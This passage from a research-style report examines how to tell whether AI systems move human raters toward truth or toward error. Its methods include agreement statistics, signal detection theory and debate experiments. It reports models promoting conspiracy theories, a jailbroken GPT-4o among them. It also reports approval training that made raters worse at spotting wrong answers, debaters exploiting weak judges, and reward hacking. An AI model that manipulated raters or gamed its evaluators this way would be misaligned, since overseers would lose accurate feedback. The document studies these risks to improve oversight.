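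Both measures can be very low when almost all the verdicts are the same. In one test in *ragR* (2026), two people agreed on 29 of 30 statements, but kappa was 0. One of them had marked all 30 as supported and the other 29, so the agreement expected by chance was also 29 out of 30. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts agreed 84.7% of the time on whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct, but kappa was only 0.12.

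Neither measure depends on whether the ratings are correct. If two raters approve every answer that sounds confident and reject all the others, kappa is 1 no matter how many of their verdicts are wrong.

### Chance-level agreement among raters who were mostly right

Raters can also be right most of the time while agreeing no more than chance would predict. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) had a small language model answer questions normally and then again under instructions to manipulate the reader subtly, for instance by implying expertise it didn't have. For a third version, they used a steering vector, a change to the model's internal activity, to push the manipulative answer towards honesty.

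For each of 130 questions, three people saw three responses in random order and chose the most and least manipulative. In 72% of the ratings, they ranked the response written under manipulative instructions as more manipulative than the normal one. Pairs of raters agreed on this comparison 59% of the time. Chance agreement was 0.72² + 0.28² = 60%, which gives a kappa of about −0.02.

Eshuijs and colleagues simulated three independent raters who had the same 72% tendency but no information about individual questions, and got the same rate of majority verdicts. They conclude that their human ratings show the instructions made responses more manipulative overall, but do not show that raters agreed about particular questions.

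A kappa near zero doesn't mean that these raters were guessing. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to independent raters who each give the expected answer 72% of the time. A majority of three would give it 81% of the time, and a majority of eleven 94%. Kappa is near zero because the expected answer was always the response written under manipulative instructions, so the raters' shared tendency to choose that response counts as chance agreement. If the researchers had recorded the same verdicts under labels assigned at random to the two responses, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.18.

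The expected answer is also an imperfect ground truth. Some normal responses were manipulative too, particularly in four of the 13 categories, which Eshuijs and colleagues left out of their later tests. A rater who gave the unexpected answer may therefore sometimes have been right.

### Raters who agree more with each other than with the truth

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the truth (0.49).

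If raters agreed only because their ratings tracked the truth, the correlation between two of them would be 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.63. After controlling for the truth, it is still (0.63 − 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.24) = 0.51, so raters tended to make the same mistakes about the same programs.

A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of independent raters:

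effective number = number of raters ÷ (1 + (number of raters − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

If about half of the programs were right and raters approved about half, the raters' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.51. Eleven raters would then be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (11 ÷ 6.1).

AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate their shared errors. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes,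 So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from one model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Raters can make the same error without being manipulated. For example, a program that failed only on unusual inputs could pass every rater's simple tests. To find out why raters agree, researchers need to vary what the raters have in common.

### What researchers can vary

Researchers can vary four things, each of which produces different patterns depending on whether raters agree because they are right or because they share an error. These patterns are evidence but not proof, since a misconception that everyone holds could pass all four tests.

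| What varies | Pattern that suggests truth | Pattern that suggests shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments: raters read a case for each side | Most choose the same answer even if the two advocates swap sides | The verdict follows the more persuasive advocate |
| Evidence: each rater checks a different part | Raters agree, and those whose part contradicts the answer reject it | Raters approve just as often when their part contradicts the answer |
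| Starting beliefs: half of the raters begin with the opposite view | Both groups reach the same verdict, whichever side the AI takes | Both groups move to the AI's side, whichever side that is |
| Exposure: one group never sees the AI's argument | That group reaches the same verdict if it has enough time | Only the group that saw the argument reaches the verdict |

### Opposite beliefs and opposing arguments

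Two recent experiments presented opposing arguments to people with opposite starting beliefs, a design from research on debate between AI systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Some participants started with a correct general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, and others with a false one. They chose between two more specific statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Some read arguments for both statements, while others talked to a single adviser that argued for either the true one or the false one.

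| Share who chose the true statement | Correct general belief | False general belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides: before | 62% | 20% | 42 points |
| Both sides: after | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| One adviser: before | 60% | 38% | 23 points |
| One adviser: after | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The groups who read both sides moved closer together, mainly because people with the false belief became more accurate, as you would expect if they were responding to the truth. People who talked to one adviser didn't converge or become more accurate, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

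The convergence was only partial, since most people who started with the false belief still chose the wrong statement. The groups that read both sides also had only 92 people. Their overall improvement, from 41% to 58%, was statistically significant, but the improvement among those who started with the false belief was not after correction for the number of tests.

Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted their votes. After reading both sides, panels in which most members had started with the correct belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for panels in which most had started with the false belief. A researcher who recruited only panels of the second kind could get a clear majority for the wrong answer.

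Discussing their verdicts afterwards did not make raters more accurate. Accuracy went from 63% to 62% in groups of people, and from 49% to 44% in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies that had to reach a consensus. Raters who agree after a discussion may have given in to the majority, so researchers should record each verdict before anyone talks.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before hearing any arguments, the mainstream group was right about specific claims 64% of the time and the sceptics 62%. After the raters had questioned two AI advisers on opposite sides of a claim, those figures rose to 71% and 69%. Because the two groups were about equally accurate from the start, this was a weaker test of whether people with opposite beliefs converge on the truth than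 Carro and colleagues' experiment.

In Rahman and colleagues' results for a single adviser, the share of raters who sided with the adviser rose from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. These increases, 22 and 24 points, are so similar that a rise in agreement was almost no evidence of whether the adviser was right. The raters' final verdicts had a correlation of 0.20 with the truth, compared with 0.41 for raters who had heard both sides.

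### Raters with separate evidence

Real situations come closest to Condorcet's theorem when each person has their own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this with people rating an AI's answers, but it would be easy to do with programs.

Suppose a faulty program passes 80% of all possible tests. If eleven raters all run the same three tests, there is a 51% chance that they all approve it. If each rater runs three different tests chosen at random, the program has to pass 33 tests to win unanimous approval, and the chance of that is 0.8^33, or about 0.06%. Unanimous approval is therefore weak evidence in the first case and very strong evidence in the second. Letting raters write their own tests, as Wen and colleagues did, doesn't make their agreement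 strong evidence if they all think of the same easy tests.

A program that fails 1% of tests would still pass all 33 random tests about 72% of the time, so the raters would probably all agree and be wrong.

When an AI answers a question about a long story, researchers could give raters different chapters along with the AI's argument for its answer. Raters whose chapter is irrelevant to the question should say they can't tell whether the answer is right. If they approve the answer about as often as raters who read the crucial chapter, the argument probably convinced both groups.

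### Raters who never see the AI's answer

A control group shows how much of the agreement comes from the AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to label the themes in 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each quote. Some saw labels suggested by an AI and others saw none.

Without suggestions, the five raters unanimously chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, the figure rose to 38%. The share chosen by at least three raters rose from 40% to more than 80%.

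The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The control group found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the raters' majority verdicts to grade the AI models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Meta's Llama scored 0.44 when graded against people who had seen no suggestions. Each model scored 0.79 when graded against people who had seen its own suggestions. The two models often chose different labels, so the raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions and those who saw Llama's can't have been converging on the same truth.

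However, the task was subjective, and there was no ground truth for which labels were better. Suggestions can also help raters notice things they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), in which people label what a text reveals about its speaker, therefore shows raters the AI's labels only after they have given their own. On the examples where people and the AI disagreed, nearly all of people's original labels were correct, but they had often missed about half of the labels that applied. Labels counted as correct if they matched a set that people had revised after seeing the AI's suggestions, which may have favoured the AI. But some of the missed labels clearly applied. For example, the AI had correctly labelled a remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which people had missed.

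## How to measure whether raters were moved toward truth or toward error

When an AI changes people's ratings, it may have shown them something they had missed or talked them into a mistake. Approval and confidence can rise in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the AI, and how far it moves them when it argues for a right answer and when it argues for a wrong one.

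### Giving the AI a side at random

The basic experiment uses questions with two possible answers, one of which the researchers know to be right. A random draw decides which answer the AI argues for, and a separate group answers without an AI. Every question appears in all three conditions, so it doesn't matter that some questions are harder than others. The results give three quantities:

gain = accuracy when the AI argues for the truth − accuracy without the AI

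loss = accuracy without the AI − accuracy when the AI argues for the falsehood

truth advantage = gain − loss

The truth advantage is positive if persuasion works better for true claims than for false ones.

Results can be badly misleading without the group that has no AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people taking a quiz followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The gap between those rates overstates the advantage for truth, because people who took the quiz alone were already right 70.2% of the time. Compared with them, accuracy rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. The truth advantage is the rise minus the fall, or −2.9 points,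 which is well within the margin of error.

The gain and the loss are both calculated from the accuracy of the group without an AI, so any error in measuring that accuracy affects both results. This group should therefore be larger than the others, but Liu and colleagues had only 180 people working alone, compared with 354 working with Claude.

What the control group sees also matters. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read information cards that favoured one option. Comparing this group with people who talked to the AI shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but not the full effect of hearing only one side.

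Some experiments, such as those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measure movement towards the AI's position instead. This shows how persuasive the AI was, but not whether it helped.

Easy questions distort the truth advantage. If people get 90% right on their own, an AI that argues for the truth can add at most 10 points, while one that argues for falsehoods can take away up to 90. The measured advantage may be negative even if people find true arguments more convincing. Questions that people get right about half the time leave roughly equal room for gains and losses.

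The truth advantage doesn't show whether people are better off with the AI, because that also depends on how often the AI is right:

change in accuracy = (share of questions the AI gets right × gain) − (share it gets wrong × loss)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The results imply that AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. The truth advantage was close to zero, but people still gained about 3 points overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An equally persuasive AI that was right half the time would have barely improved their accuracy.

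Researchers could run the experiment with models from before and after training to study its effects. If only the gain grows, the model has become better at moving raters toward the truth. If the gain and the loss grow equally, it has become more persuasive whether or not it is right.

False claims that a model is assigned to defend may differ from its own mistakes. A model trained to be honest may argue weakly for them, which would overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth. Assigned falsehoods may also be easier to detect, since the model has already failed to detect its own mistakes.

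### Sensitivity and response bias

Raters may approve more wrong answers because they have become worse at recognising them or because they have become more willing to approve any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. In perception research, for example, *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception* uses it to measure people's ability to distinguish strong from weak stimuli separately from their general tendency to report one or the other.

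Applied to raters, the theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater approves any answer whose impression is above some threshold. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the hit rate and the false positive rate are enough to calculate both measures:

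sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, 1.28 for 90% and −0.52 for 30%. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. It is 0 if the rater can't tell them apart. Response bias is 0 for a neutral rater and negative for one who leans toward approval.

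The first two columns of figures in this table come from the invented example of 100 answers. The last column shows another way approval could have reached 75%.

| | Before training | After: readier to approve | After: less able to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Approval | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Raters' accuracy | 70% | 65% | 55% |
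| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.77 | −0.68 |

In the original example, sensitivity barely changes. Raters can still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they now approve answers they would have rejected earlier. In the last column, they have also lost most of their ability to tell right from wrong answers.

A shift in only response bias suggests that something made right and wrong answers look better by about the same amount. The model may have become more confident or written longer explanations, or raters may have come to trust it more. If raters judge a mixture of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, they can't be using a lower threshold for the trained model, so its answers themselves must look better.

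A fall in sensitivity suggests that ratings of wrong answers have risen more than ratings of right ones. This could happen if the model learned to hide its errors or invent evidence for false claims. It could also happen if the model stopped making obvious errors, so researchers still need to match wrong answers by difficulty.

Neither pattern proves or rules out manipulation. A model that backed every answer with an invented quotation might shift only raters' response bias, because the quotations would make right answers more convincing as well as wrong ones.

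A shift toward approval isn't always harmful either. In the table, it lowers raters' accuracy from 70% to 65% because half of the answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers were right, the same shift would raise accuracy from 70% to 85%, although raters would approve twice as many wrong answers as before.

Berger and colleagues found people too reluctant to accept advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% if it was wrong. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a response bias of 0.63. Participants weren't good at recognising correct advice, but many would have done better by accepting more advice, because the AI was usually right.

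Wen and colleagues' experiment on approval training looks more like the last column. If half of the outputs were right, sensitivity (the hit rate minus the false positive rate) equals twice the raters' accuracy minus 1. On that assumption, sensitivity fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 in the reading task with the general reward, and from about 1.0 to 0.2 in programming. With the task-specific reward, it fell from about 0.4 to −0.4, meaning that raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones. These rough estimates suggest that raters didn't only lower their standards but also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

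In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, by contrast, people judged whether two photos showed the same person after seeing an algorithm's verdict. The margins of error for sensitivity overlapped across all three conditions, so there was no clear sign that the algorithm changed how well people could tell faces apart. Some people made no errors of one kind, and z has no value at 0% or 100%, so the researchers could not calculate sensitivity for each person. They used group averages instead, which can hide differences between people.

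*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the same theory to explain why people believe false information, and adds a third cause, myside bias, which is the tendency to accept claims more readily when they fit one's own views. Studies of sycophancy should therefore calculate response bias separately for answers that agree with the rater. A flattering model could lower the rater's threshold for accepting those answers alone, and an average over all answers might hide the change.

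Signal detection theory can also help with easy questions. On the z scale, Claude's arguments in Liu and colleagues' quiz moved people equally far towards the truth and towards falsehood (0.40 each), so the small disadvantage for truth disappears.

### Fact-checkers with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that made its own mistakes. Paid online raters judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. The ground truth was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers. The assistant, a Gemini model with a search engine, looked up evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

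The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, and it was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output or none at all. The table compares three of the groups.

| | No assistant | Evidence only | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
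| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% | about 45% |
| Overall accuracy | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.60 |

The 45% is the value needed to produce the overall accuracy, and it is consistent with the significant fall that Jain and colleagues found. The estimates in the last two rows count agreement with the assistant's verdict as approval, even for people who never saw the verdict.

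When people were shown the reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose by nearly 15 points in cases where the assistant was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong. Overall accuracy hides this split, since it rose by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. People became much more willing to agree with the assistant, but hardly better at recognising its mistakes. The result resembles the original invented example, with steady sensitivity and a large shift in response bias.

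Showing raters evidence without the assistant's reasoning or verdicts worked better. It raised accuracy by 8 points when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when the assistant was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that search results can be useful even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The group without an assistant was less accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, so those sentences were probably harder. That difficulty would explain part of the gap between 86% and 45%. A fair measure of the assistant's effect compares people with and without it on the same sentences.

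Nobody told this assistant to mislead anyone, and the interface warned people that it could be wrong. The loss therefore shows that people relied on bad advice, not that the assistant manipulated them. However, Jain and colleagues generated up to 50 outputs per sentence and showed people one that a reward model scored highly. This selection may have favoured convincing explanations for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. No group saw outputs chosen at random, so we can't tell how much the selection mattered.

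Jain and colleagues also tried paying a bonus for accuracy, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted people when the assistant was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences rose to 74.1% and the evidence no longer helped. Showing people everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An assistant that helps beginners can evidently make the same people less accurate once they have improved, so researchers need to measure gains and losses again as raters gain experience.

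### What accuracy leaves out

Flattery, a bad argument or an invented quotation can persuade a rater to approve a correct answer. The rater's accuracy then improves, even though they have no better reason to believe the answer than before.

Researchers could test whether the AI taught raters something by giving them similar questions later, without the AI. Raters who learned how to check a quotation should do better on new quotations, while raters who were merely flattered should not. The test can miss honest explanations that are too specific to help with other questions.

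The opposite problem is that an AI can argue honestly for a false belief. For example, a model might recommend a treatment based on a study that later turned out to contain an error. In an accuracy score, this counts the same as a lie.

Whether honest error can count as manipulation depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes theories in which manipulators trick people into a faulty belief, emotion or reason. Some philosophers require the influencer to regard it as faulty, which rules out honest mistakes, while others go by whether it is actually faulty. Applying the first standard to an AI requires evidence about what the model represents as true, which ground truth about the answer can't provide.

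An overall gain in accuracy can also hide serious harm on a few questions. For example, an AI might raise people's accuracy from 70% to 80% on 95 routine questions about medicines, but lower it from 90% to 40% on five questions about dangerous drug combinations. Overall accuracy would rise from 71% to 78%. But if a mistake about a dangerous combination does 50 times as much harm as a routine one, total harm would roughly triple.

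Researchers can weight errors by their consequences, but they need to know beforehand which questions matter most and include enough of them in the test. An AI that was honest about everything except its developer's products could pass a general test with only one or two questions about those products.

### Manipulating people into believing the truth

Philosophers disagree about whether leading someone to a true belief can be manipulation, and about whether it is wrong. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) argues that it can be both manipulative and wrong, which is directly relevant to an AI that chooses what evidence to show. Breakey imagines Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her view on abortion. She deliberately leaves out some facts about foetal development because she thinks they would mislead him into rejecting that view. Everything she says is true, and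 she sincerely believes her conclusion.

Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", provided Bob has no compelling reason to expect Anna to hold such facts back. Bob wants to decide based on everything he would consider relevant, and Anna has secretly made part of that decision for him. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only if Bob doesn't know about it.

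Breakey adds that Bob's belief is fragile even if it is true, because he may abandon it when he discovers the missing facts. He will probably also trust Anna less, and he has lost a chance to correct whatever fault in his reasoning worried her.

Harm in the process, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, also doesn't depend on what people end up believing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that many ethicists similarly consider manipulation harmful in itself because its targets are not in control of their own behaviour.

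There are also reasons to make the outcome part of the test. If manipulation means causing an objectively faulty state of mind, a true belief held for good reasons is hard to call faulty, even if the speaker left something out. Under one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation typically works against the target's interests. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

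Counting every influence that bypasses conscious reasoning as manipulation would also be too broad. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. A rater who trusts an AI because it has usually been right may not be manipulated either.

Others accept that withholding evidence is manipulative but defend it when it leads to better beliefs. A doctor might leave out a frightening but irrelevant fact so that a patient accepts a treatment they need. Courts sometimes keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors because it could mislead them. Breakey replies that jurors know about such rules, so the court isn't deceiving them about what they will hear. He allows exceptions in rare emergencies, but thinks good consequences don't normally justify overriding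 someone's judgment. He also warns that people tend to overestimate how often they are right, so Anna may be steering Bob into an error that the missing facts would have prevented.

His reply makes the experiments with assigned sides more questionable. An AI that argues only for the truth may still leave out evidence against it, and part of its measured gain may come from that omission. Liu and colleagues warned people that their partner's input might not be helpful, but didn't tell them that the partner had been assigned a side to argue.

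Accuracy scores cannot settle whether manipulation should be defined by its method or by its results. Suppose that two advisers each raise accuracy from 70% to 80% on the same questions, one by presenting all the relevant evidence and the other by flattering people and hiding inconvenient facts. Anyone who defines manipulation by its method will judge the two advisers differently, while someone who defines it by its results may not.

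Researchers can still use Breakey's sunlight test to compare the methods by telling half of each adviser's participants, before the conversation, exactly how the adviser chooses what to say. If disclosure eliminates the second adviser's gain but not the honest adviser's, the second adviser depended on people not knowing what it was doing. The two disclosures need to match in length and tone, because any warning might make people distrust good arguments too.

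## Whether people are persuaded more easily toward truth than toward error

Raters hear arguments for both right and wrong answers. If arguments for right answers are reliably more persuasive, raters will tend to favor those answers even when they can't check them. Researchers who study debate between AI systems have reasons to expect this advantage, and several experiments with human judges have found it. In other experiments, where a single AI argued for whichever side the researchers chose, people moved about as far toward falsehoods as toward truths.

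### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by making them argue with each other. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others.

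"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passport delays, but can now decide. The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument, and a debater who changes the subject loses.

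A mathematical example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million. The judge can't recount them, but can ask her for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. If these add up to her total, at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to a false one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice's first count had been correct, Bob would never have a false half to point to, and he would lose.

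Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge who can only do quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer directly can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

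The proof assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also requires facts that neither side can fake. As Irving and colleagues put it, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the proof also assumes the honest side can carry out a calculation whose length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed debates in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many.

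The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits and an automatic judge that was given only a few pixels of each image. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with people as both debaters and judges. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns in the two roles. They debated hard questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Debaters could read the story, but judges saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters told them.

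Debaters could support their claims with short quotations, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. In each round, the two sides together could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. In a comparison setup called consultancy, judges talked to a single adviser, who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer and had twice as much space per turn. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

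The 74% is more surprising than it looks. Judges started at close to 50:50, and the adviser was lying about half the time, so judges who simply believed the adviser would have been right about half the time. If the two kinds of session were equally common, the truth advantage for a single adviser is:

(accuracy with an honest adviser − 50) − (50 − accuracy with a lying adviser) = 2 × 74 − 100 = 48 points

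So true arguments worked much better than false ones even without an opponent. The verified quotations probably helped, because a liar had to find real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. The judges had also played the other roles, so they knew the tricks.

Michael and colleagues also examined the errors. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts after debates, and the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of those after consultancies. They expect the first kind of error to become rarer with more skilled debaters and the second to become more common with more skilled advisers, which would widen the gap between the two methods. But when GPT-4 played the debaters and advisers, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The comparison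 between debate and consultancy also isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies were added several months into the project.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) kept the hidden text but used language models as debaters. This time human judges benefited substantially, according to Carro and colleagues, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' performance. The second finding supports the claim that lying is harder, because extra persuasiveness could have helped both sides equally.

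Results from other settings are less encouraging. In two earlier experiments, debates of only one or two turns did not help people answer QuALITY questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes a 2024 study in which models debated about code in front of people who couldn't program, with mostly negative results. One possible reason it discusses is that judges need a minimum level of ability before debate can help them.

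### Debates about real facts

The two recent experiments with human judges, one by Rahman and colleagues and one by Carro and colleagues, used questions about the real world. One covered COVID-19 and the other covered new technologies. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

| | What supported the arguments | One adviser | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
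| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of reference sources | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | The debaters' own claims | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

In all three experiments, judges did better when the adviser had an opponent. With one adviser, accuracy rose only where software guaranteed that quotations were genuine. The experiments differ in many other ways. For example, Michael and colleagues' advisers in these figures were people, and their judges had a lot of practice. But the pattern fits the requirement for facts that a liar can't fake.

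In Carro and colleagues' study, people were persuaded more easily toward truth than toward error when the adviser had an opponent, but not when there was only one adviser. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), and 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). With one adviser, the rates were almost equal, at 41% and 44%. People changed their answers less often after a debate, but when they did, it was usually from wrong to right.

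Rahman and colleagues found something similar among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, who changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of debates. For sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two methods.

In some of Carro and colleagues' debates, the true side was fairly easy to defend. Each debater had to stay consistent with a general view of the topic, so the one defending a false statement about American aviation policy had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The opponent only had to mention Concorde to rebut this. Judges were still right just 58% of the time across all topics.

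The advantage also depended on the judge. Carro and colleagues showed debates on the same topics to AI judges, without telling them what to believe beforehand. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Both changes were statistically significant. A debate that helps people find the truth can therefore mislead an AI that replaces them as a judge during training.

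Debaters can also adapt to the judge during training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training in front of a weaker AI judge made answers to maths problems more accurate, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They cite another 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. So there is evidence that competition helps during training, but not that it removes the incentive to mislead.

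### An AI that argues for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied how well an AI persuades people when no opposing AI argues back. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and participants rated the theory again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75.

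The first experiment used a "jailbroken" version of GPT-4o, which had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training. The second used the standard model. In the third, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker with internet access scored the model's claims from 0 to 100.

| | Jailbroken | Standard | Told to be accurate |
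|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| Fall in belief when it argued against | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy of its claims when arguing for | 70 | 77 | 90 |
| Accuracy of its claims when arguing against | 79 | 89 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the rise and the fall in belief did not differ significantly in size. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. When asked, the standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the jailbroken one, and about as effectively.

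In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than toward error, which the averages do not show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading AI more often produced small changes, which left people thinking the theory might have some merit.

People liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the conspiracy theory. They also rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and no more biased. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after conversations with the misleading AI and by 0.37 after conversations with the other one. The standard model got a similar pattern of ratings. Using these ratings as a reward would train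 the model to promote conspiracy theories.

This result could have explanations other than a preference for falsehood. Everyone had picked a theory they found at least partly believable, so the misleading AI partly agreed with them while the other AI contradicted them. Claims in favour of a conspiracy theory may also be more novel than the official account. But training would reward an AI for using flattery and novelty just as much as for using any appeal of falsehood itself.

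Conspiracy theories are also only a stand-in for false claims. Costello and colleagues chose them because most are very unlikely to be true, but acknowledge that some are not false. If a participant's theory was correct, the "misleading" AI moved that person toward the truth. The study also had no group that rated a theory twice without talking to an AI about it. If belief tends to rise or fall on a second rating, one direction of persuasion will look stronger than it was.

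The design has an advantage over many quizzes because belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. Participants started near the middle of the scale, averaging about 55 in the group that heard the case against.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

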